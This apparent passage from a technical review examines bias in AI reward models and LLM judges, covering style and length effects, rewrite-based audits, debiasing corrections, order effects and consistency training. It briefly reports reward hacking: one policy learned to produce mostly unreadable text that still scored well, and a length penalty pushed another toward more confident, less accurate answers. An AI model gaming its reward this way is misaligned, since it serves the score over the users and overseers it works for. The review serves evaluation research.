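The next table includes a rough estimate of the bias toward elaborate style, equal to half the difference between the logits of the Easy and Hard accuracies. This is the earlier calculation of b, with style in place of position. The scores for INF-ORM come from *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) and those for BR-RM from *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026).

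| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Style push, in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 1.11 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | −0.26 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.8 | 79.7 | 52.4 | 1.23 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | 91.7 | 87.3 | 76.1 | 0.62 |

INF-ORM scores higher than the 2024 Skywork model on Hard because it is better at recognising right answers, though style affects its scores at least as much. Hard accuracy depends on both this skill and resistance to style, so auditors should read it alongside Normal and Easy accuracy. SOLAR has the second-highest Hard score in the table because it slightly favours plain answers, which is also a bias.

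Scores have risen since 2024, when the best model averaged 70.1%. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model, at 92.8%. Since 92.8% is the average of the three splits, the model's Hard accuracy must be at least 78%.

### Rewriting twice

RM-Bench compares originals with rewritten texts, and a language model that rewrites an answer tends to change more than it was asked to. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o corrected nearly all typos, whatever the instruction. If the originals contain typos, the comparison partly measures the effect of correcting them.

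An auditor can test a reward model that sees one answer at a time by having another model rewrite each answer twice. To test the effect of length, for example, the auditor has GPT-4o shorten a long answer, then expand the short version. The auditor compares the reward model's scores for the two rewrites and ignores the original.

Suppose the reward is the sum of two parts. One part, A, depends on the feature being tested and on content that rewriting leaves alone. The other depends on incidental properties, such as spelling, and equals e₀ for the original, e₁ after one rewrite and e₂ after two. For an answer that starts with the feature,

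single rewrite: (A₁ + e₀) − (A₀ + e₁) = (A₁ − A₀) + (e₀ − e₁)

double rewrite: (A₁ + e₂) − (A₀ + e₁) = (A₁ − A₀) + (e₂ − e₁)

where A₁ and A₀ are the values with and without the feature. The true effect is A₁ − A₀. In the double rewrite, both texts carry the marks of rewriting, so e₂ − e₁ averages to zero if those marks are worth the same in both directions.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't affect its reward. They added typing errors only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review had a reward of −7.6. It scored −5.6 when rewritten to start with a consonant, and the same when rewritten again to start with a vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly gives zero. Across the dataset, the error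 in the single-rewrite estimate grew as they added more typing errors, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

The cancellation assumes, first, that rewriting leaves the same marks in either direction. Changes to length could easily violate this, because shortening an answer drops facts, and lengthening it again may mean inventing new ones. The second assumption is that the two parts of the reward add without interacting. If good spelling raises the reward more in long answers than in short ones, the double rewrite measures the effect of length on text that GPT-4o has already polished, which may differ from its effect on the originals.

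On real reward models, double rewriting gave much smaller estimates of length's effect than simply comparing long and short answers in the same data. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may partly reflect other differences between long and short answers. The method costs about $60 for 25,000 reviews. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a later study of reward model biases, also used rewrites and re-rewrites by GPT-4o.

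### When style has no average effect

An average effect of zero doesn't mean that style is harmless. Here are invented rewards for a right and a wrong answer to the same question:

| | Plain | Markdown | Effect of Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2.0 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| Wrong answer | 1.2 | 1.8 | +0.6 |
| Average | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |

The right answer leads by 0.8 when both are plain, but the wrong answer leads by 0.4 when both use Markdown. Double rewriting would estimate the average effect of Markdown as zero. Comparing Easy with Hard wouldn't reveal a problem either, because the right answer leads by 0.2 both when only it uses Markdown (Easy) and when only the wrong answer does (Hard).

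The interaction is the right answer's lead in Markdown minus its lead in plain text, or −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. Because Markdown reverses the ranking, rescaling the scores cannot remove the interaction. In RM-Bench, such reversals would appear as differences between the diagonal cells, but the Normal score hides these differences by averaging the cells. An auditor should therefore report the diagonal cells separately and count the pairs whose ranking changes when both answers change style together.

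Finding an interaction on one pair takes many repeated runs with a pairwise judge, but only four scores from a scalar model, which have almost no noise. The remaining uncertainty is about the edits and whether other questions would show the same pattern.

### Do edits change the content?

The main objection to these designs is that edits change content as well as presentation, so a change in reward may be justified. In RM-Bench's chat section, concise right answers average 40 tokens, about a ninth of the length of the detailed ones. The concise answers can't contain the same information, so a person might reasonably prefer the detailed ones. Summarizing a wrong answer might also remove the error.

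Fein and colleagues tested how the length of an answer affects reward models' choices. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite correct solutions to school mathematics problems at more than twice the length, then compared both versions with a wrong solution of ordinary length. AllenAI's 8B reward model chose the correct solution 81.2% of the time when it was short and 56.2% when it was long. An older model based on DeBERTa chose the correct solution 49.5% of the time when it was short and 83.7% when it was long, so it was mostly rewarding length.

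Fein and colleagues conclude that newer models overcorrect and penalise length. This is plausible, but they lengthened only the correct solutions. Without long wrong solutions, the test can't show whether the newer models penalise all long answers or are just worse at recognising correct answers when they are long. Also, only the long versions had been rewritten, which may have added mistakes or awkward phrasing.

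The most direct check is to have people confirm that a right answer is still right after it is rewritten and that a wrong one still contains its error. For code and mathematics, software can do much of this with unit tests and known solutions. But Reber and colleagues acknowledge that no objective standard exists for a good rewrite, and that judging one is partly subjective.

Placebo edits test whether the editing process itself changes the reward. The auditor asks the rewriting model for a change that shouldn't matter, such as a different first letter, or for a paraphrase in the same style. If the reward moves as much as it did after the real edit, the auditor has no evidence that style was the cause. The placebo has to be about as extensive as the real edit, because changing one word can't show what happens when a model rewrites a whole page.

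If GPT-4o writes every edited version, its style could affect the result. Fein and colleagues found that rewards correlate weakly with how closely a text resembles a particular language model's writing, typically at about 0.1 but at 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. An effect that appears with several unrelated models as editors is more likely to come from the feature under test. Editors can still share habits, so agreement between them doesn't replace the human check.

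A script can make some edits without a language model, such as adding a prefix, removing bold type or reordering a list of options. It changes no other words, which avoids most of the objection. But for some features, presentation is part of the content. An expression of doubt, for example, gives the reader information, and whether a reward model should penalise it depends on whether the answer is correct.

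### Correcting reward models

Several papers from 2026 try to remove these biases without retraining the reward model. Fein and colleagues average the model's internal activations over examples with a feature, such as verbosity, and subtract the average over examples without it. This gives a direction p, scaled to length 1. They then remove that direction from the activation h of each new answer before the model turns it into a reward:

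corrected h = h − (p · h)p

The length correction raised the AllenAI model's accuracy on long correct solutions from 56.2% to 75.5% and barely changed its accuracy on short ones. The average accuracy of five models on RewardBench 2, a general test, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. A similar correction removed nearly all of the accuracy lost to expressions of doubt. It failed for sycophancy because it made the models agree less with users who were right as well as those who were wrong.

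Shinoda and colleagues instead look for neurons whose activity correlates with length, exclamation marks or three other surface features, and hold them at their median values. They compared this with a regression that estimates the effect of length on the reward and subtracts it. These are the RM-Bench results for two scalar models:

| Model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
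| GRM-gemma2-2B, none | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| GRM-gemma2-2B, regression | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| GRM-gemma2-2B, fixed neurons | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 | 68.6 |
| FsfairX, none | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX, regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX, fixed neurons | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

If a model's Easy score is high because it gives elaborate answers higher scores, removing that preference should lower it. Shinoda and colleagues nevertheless count the regression's lower Easy scores as a drawback, and present their own method as avoiding this trade-off. A model with no style preference would score about the same on all three splits, which the regression nearly achieves for GRM-gemma2-2B. For FsfairX, the regression overcorrects and creates a preference for plain answers. Fixing the neurons avoids the trade-off largely because it changes the scores so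 little.

*SteerRM* (2026) also intervenes on a finished model, by suppressing internal features linked to formatting. Its largest reported gain on Hard is 13.2 points. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) instead reweighted each preference pair and retrained the model. Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, Easy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and Normal fell by 1.5 points. They used RM-Bench to choose the weights, so RewardBench 2, where the score fell by 1.4 points, is a more independent check for side effects.

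All these corrections start from a list of suspected features. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tries to find such features automatically by proposing explanations for a reward model's preferences and testing them with edited answers. From 50 pairs scored by one model, it identified six possible biases, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language.

A correction can also shift the bias to something the audit doesn't measure. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a scalar reward model and a penalty for length. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy close to their starting values.

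Tests on a fixed set of answers can miss a correction that only moves the bias elsewhere, because training leads the language model to write answers unlike those in the test. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only from such a set can reliably distinguish this kind of correction from a successful one. They recommend also using the corrected reward model for best-of-N selection or a short training run, with at least two different starting models, and recording any changes in the answers' length, confidence and sycophancy.

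## Does removing order effects make verdicts more accurate?

Removing order effects often makes verdicts slightly more accurate, but it can't correct errors that a judge makes in every order. In one test, GPT-5.4 picked the most factual answer 89% of the time when given the answers in seven different orders, compared with 86% when given the same order seven times. Training can also make a judge more consistent without making it right more often.

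### Measuring a bias and improving a decision

An auditor can measure a bias precisely and remove it without improving any decision. If a judge scores every answer half a point too high because it favours the last option on its rating scale, removing that bias doesn't change the ranking of the answers. Removing order effects improves decisions only if order was causing wrong verdicts.

Suppose a judge's score for an answer differs from the answer's true quality for three reasons. A lasting error stays the same in every call, an order error changes with the order, and a run error changes between identical calls. Let L, O and R be the average squared sizes of these errors, and assume that they are independent. The average of K calls then has a squared error of

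L + O + R/K, if every call uses the same randomly chosen order

L + O/K + R/K, if every call uses a new random order.

With L = 4, O = 2 and R = 1, a single call has a squared error of 7. Seven repeats of one order reduce it to 6.1 and seven random orders reduce it to 4.4, but no number of calls gets it below 4. Random orders leave O/K of the error from order effects. Exact balancing can remove at most that amount, so its advantage over random orders shrinks as the number of orders grows.

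### Six judges and a five-point scale

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* compared balanced, random and fixed orders of a rubric, a list describing what each score from 1 to 5 means. Six open models each scored one text at a time, with ten calls per text under each plan. The balanced plan used the five rotations of the list and the five rotations of its reverse, so each score appeared twice in each position. The random plan used ten shuffled lists, and the fixed plan repeated the usual list from 1 to 5.

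Under the balanced plan, a judge that ignores position picks each place on the list 20% of the time, whatever scores it gives. The table shows how often each judge picked the first and last places when it scored summaries. The last two columns show how much higher each judge's correlation with human ratings was under the balanced plan than under the fixed one. Figures in brackets have a 95% interval that includes zero.

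| Judge | First place | Last place | Gain on stories | Gain on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 0.070 | 0.027 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 0.075 | 0.083 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | (−0.004) | 0.035 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 0.076 | (0.011) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | (−0.009) | 0.050 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | (0.021) | 0.018 |

Balancing improved the judges' agreement with people in 8 of the 12 cases and never clearly reduced it. All six judges gained on at least one dataset, including GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no bias, and Qwen3.5-27B gained as much on stories as the two most biased judges did. These results don't fit well with the paper's conclusion that balancing helps only judges with a strong bias.

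Part of the gain from balancing may come from finer averages rather than reduced bias. The judges ran at temperature zero, where repeating an identical prompt returns almost the same whole number each time. Ten different orders return a mixture of numbers, and their average can separate texts that a single whole number would leave tied. Repeating the fixed order ten times captured only 8% of the gain, but this was a weak control for the number of calls because the repeats were nearly identical. A better control would repeat the fixed order at a temperature above zero. Raising the temperature improved Qwen3.5-9B's correlation on stories from 0.22 to 0.31 without reducing its position bias, an improvement the paper also attributes to finer averages. The other five judges' correlations hardly changed.

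Random orders did nearly as well as balanced ones. The two methods' correlations with human ratings differed by at most 0.015, and in 10 of 12 cases the interval for the difference included zero. Three balanced orders gave 70% of the gain from ten, and five gave 87%. The paper therefore advises that a few random shuffles are enough if the only aim is to agree better with people. Telling the judge to ignore the order left the bias almost unchanged, but adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, cut it by about a third.

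The top-scoring answer can change on many prompts even when correlation changes little. On three datasets with four candidate texts per prompt, switching from the fixed order to the balanced average changed the top choice, and therefore the answer best-of-N selection would pick, on 15–41% of prompts. For GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, the range was 21–38%.

Some of those changes probably just break ties, since two or more of four texts scored in whole numbers from 1 to 5 will often tie for the top score. Comparing two separate sets of ten random orders would show how often the top choice changes by chance. The new top choice also isn't necessarily better.

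When a judge scores several criteria in one prompt, a criterion's position can also affect its score. This happened in 58 of 60 tests, and the largest difference in a criterion's average score between two positions was 0.80 points. Balancing the order of the criteria improved the judge's agreement with people in 6 of 12 cases, and random orders again did about as well.

### Seven orders or seven samples?

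Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, tested a method called PCFJudge on 300 questions from RewardBench 2. The judge sees four answers to each question and has to pick the most factual one. PCFJudge shows it the answers in several orders, then combines each answer's average score, its average rank, how often it ranked first and how often the judge marked it as suitably cautious.

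The headline result is a rise in accuracy from 86.00% to 91.33% with GPT-5.4, but it compares 21 calls with one. Huang and colleagues ran the seven orders three times and pooled the results. They also ran controls that make a fairer comparison possible:

| Method | Calls per question | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order, once | 1 | 86.00% | 86.33% |
| Original order, repeated | 7 | 86.00% | 86.67% |
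| Three orders | 3 | 89.33% | 87.00% |
| Seven orders | 7 | 89.33% | 88.00% |
| Seven orders, three runs pooled | 21 | 91.33% | 89.67% |

Using seven different orders raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 3.33 points, or ten questions, while repeating one order seven times didn't raise it at all. The remaining 2 points came from pooling more runs of the same procedure, so they reflect extra samples or an unlucky single run. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, varying the order gained only four questions over repeating it, which could easily be chance. Three orders gave GPT-5.4 its full gain over a single run, at less than half the cost of seven.

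The repeated-order control used the dataset's original order for every question, and the judge may have been unusually inaccurate with that order. If so, even a single call in another order would have done better, and the gain wouldn't show that combining orders helps. Measuring the accuracy of single calls in each of the seven orders would show whether this happened. A cleaner test would draw one random order for each question, repeat it seven times with sampling randomness on, and compare the result with that from seven different random orders. Both methods use seven calls and neither depends on the original order, so any difference comes from varying the order.

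Huang and colleagues also adapted the method to pairs of answers, and accuracy rose by about 3 points for both judges on 100 pairs per judge. That version also had the judge first work out the correct answer, so the gain can't be attributed solely to removing order effects.

### Training a judge to ignore order

Running a judge on several answer orders takes extra compute every time it is used. Training the judge to ignore order moves much of that compute to training. The simplest approach is to randomise the order of the answers during training, as in Rubric-ARM, so that always choosing the answer in the same position earns no more reward than guessing.

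*J1* compared this with two stronger methods. It used reinforcement learning to train three versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 22,000 artificial preference pairs. The first was trained on each pair in a single random order, and the other two on both orders. The third was rewarded only if it judged the pair correctly in both orders. The table shows results on PPE Correctness, a set of 12,700 pairs with checkable answers. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracies *J1* reports for each order and for both together.

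| Training | Average accuracy in one order | Right in both orders | Right in only one | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 30.2% | 48.4% | 21.4% |
| One random order | 58.0% | 38.3% | 39.3% | 22.4% |
| Both orders | 58.8% | 39.1% | 39.4% | 21.5% |
| Reward only if right in both | 58.3% | 43.9% | 28.8% | 27.3% |

The consistency reward made the judge's verdicts more consistent across the two orders but no more accurate. Compared with ordinary training on both orders, it reduced the share of pairs that the judge got right in only one order by 10.6 points. The share right in both orders rose by 4.8 points, and the share wrong in both rose by 5.8. An audit that reported only the share right in both orders would show a clear improvement. On JudgeBench, a harder test, average accuracy rose by 1.2 points, or about four of its 350 pairs.

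*J1* also trained a pointwise judge, which can't have an order effect, on the same pairs. This judge scored the correct answer higher on 53.8% of the PPE pairs and tied on 9.4%. *J1* reports this as better than the pairwise judge's 43.9%, but the pairwise figure counts only pairs judged correctly in both orders. With half credit for ties, the pointwise judge scores 58.5%, almost the same as the pairwise judges.

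*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a different kind of consistency. In each round, the model writes eight judgements for every training pair. The software combines their average verdict with the labels from earlier rounds to produce a new label, then rewards judgements that match it. Matching judgements get a small bonus if their written reasons resemble those of the other judgements. The reward has no term for answer order, but order effects still fell. On JudgeBench, the share of pairs that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judged correctly in both orders rose from 50.0% to 56.1%, compared with 51.1% after training on human labels.

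On RewardBench, the share of pairs that the same model judged correctly in both orders rose by 4.5 points, but its ordinary accuracy rose by only 1.7. As with *J1*, most of the improvement was in consistency between the two orders. Liang and colleagues describe their training as free of human labels, although they used such labels beforehand to remove the easiest examples. A model that learns from its own verdicts can also reinforce its mistakes. When Liang and colleagues trained the model only on its current majority verdict, its both-orders score on JudgeBench rose by 2.3 points, but its agreement with human preferences on another test fell by 1.5.

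Position weighting adjusts how much the model learns from each correct verdict. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a generative reward model for creative writing on pairs shown in both orders. If the model favoured the first slot in a batch, correct choices of that slot counted for less and correct choices of the second slot counted for more. For example, if the model chose the first slot in 40 of 64 judgements, the weight would be 24/32 = 0.75 for correct first-slot choices and 40/32 = 1.25 for correct second-slot choices.

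Even without the weighting, reinforcement learning on the swapped pairs brought the share of verdicts favoring the first slot close to 50%. The weighting only made that share vary less between batches, and Jia and colleagues don't show that it improved accuracy. A share of 50% also doesn't rule out order effects, because the model could favor the first slot on some pairs and the second on others.

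Their comparison with a scalar reward model shows another limit of removing order effects. The scalar model, trained on far more data, was more accurate on their creative writing test (64.7% against 57.5%) and couldn't have an order effect. But when they used it to train a base model, the base model learned to produce mostly unreadable text that still scored well on a public benchmark.

### Building a model that cannot see the order

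Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, changed the model's architecture so that the order of a list can't affect the output. A language model normally numbers every token in its prompt and lets each token draw information only from earlier ones. *Set-LLM* makes three changes:

1. Every item in a list starts from the same position number, so no item is first.
2. Tokens in one item can't draw information directly from tokens in another.
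3. Apart from that, tokens in the prompt can draw information from later tokens as well as earlier ones.

Reordering the items then doesn't change the calculation, and Egressy and Stühmer prove that the output stays the same. In practice, adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding slightly, so they had to run the model with 32-bit arithmetic, which is slower than the usual 16-bit arithmetic.

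The experiments covered five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of multiple-choice questions. After training on the science questions in ARC-Challenge, an ordinary Gemma 2B model averaged 55.2% accuracy across all orders, but it answered only 23.7% of questions correctly in every order. The order-invariant version scored 57.8% on both measures. With some extra general training, the order-invariant models beat the ordinary models' average accuracy in 18 of 20 comparisons. They also beat a majority vote over many orders in 16 of 20, using one call instead of up to 24.

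Some of this gain came from letting tokens attend to later text. With that change alone, Gemma 2B was still sensitive to order and scored 57.6% on ARC-Challenge. Making it order-invariant added only 0.1 points there and 0.9 to 1.6 points on the other three datasets. Removing the order effect greatly improved worst-case accuracy but barely changed average accuracy.

The method requires access to the model's weights. It also requires retraining, which took one to four hours per dataset on a single high-end GPU. Egressy and Stühmer suggest using it for AI judges but didn't test that. Judging may be harder, because the model can't directly compare a passage in one long answer with a passage in the other. Egressy and Stühmer also had to remove the options' numbers, which impose an order, so a judge would need another way to name the winner.

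### Consistent and wrong

Order-consistent judges can still disagree about which models are best. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare answers in 4,000 contests from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous chat models. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main results. They showed each judge every pair of answers in both orders and counted inconsistent verdicts as ties. They then ranked the nine chat models by each judge's verdicts and by the human votes.

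Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Nine models form 36 pairs, and each pair the rankings order differently lowers τ by 1/18.

| Judge | Same result in both orders | Pairs of models ranked differently from people | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 6 of 36 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.6% | 6 of 36 | 0.67 |
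| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85.8% | 2 of 36 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.0% | 2 of 36 | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 15 of 36 | 0.17 |

Han and Kim had predicted a median τ above 0.8, but it was 0.67. The most consistent judge, Claude Opus 5.5, was further from the human ranking than Claude Haiku 4.5, which changed its verdict more often when the order was swapped. The least consistent judge was also the furthest from the human ranking, so low consistency was of some use as a warning. But GPT-6 Luna gave the same result in both orders on more than three quarters of contests, and its ranking was not much closer to the human one than a random ranking would be. It ran with reasoning turned off, which may partly explain this.

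The judges had preferences that swapping the order of the answers can't remove. Compared with human voters, Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's models, and Opus 5.5 favoured those of Anthropic and Google. In 23 pairs of chat models, the human votes favoured one model by a clear margin. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Luna failed to reach the human result reliably on 16 of these pairs, and Opus on 8. If we take the human votes as the truth, these are lasting errors in the earlier formula.

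Requiring judges from different companies to agree caught only some errors. Haiku and Flash-Lite each matched the human result on 22 of the 23 pairs and made the same mistake on the other, so requiring them to agree did not improve accuracy. Luna reached a statistically clear result on 14 pairs and matched people on seven of them. Requiring Haiku to agree with Luna removed most of Luna's errors, but left a conclusion for only eight pairs, seven of them right. Without human votes, an auditor couldn't have told whether requiring agreement had removed errors or made no difference to accuracy.

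The votes record what users liked, which may differ from what was correct. Opus 5.5 might agree less with the voters because it gives more weight to accuracy than to presentation. Han and Kim mention this possibility but couldn't test it. Each contest also had only one vote, and nine models are few for a ranking.

The Lean proofs in the second section avoid this uncertainty. One judge was almost perfectly consistent on them but never chose the correct proof in both orders. Han and Kim recommend collecting a small set of human labels to find out which judge suits the task. Where answers are checkable, known solutions can serve the same purpose without relying on anyone's preferences.
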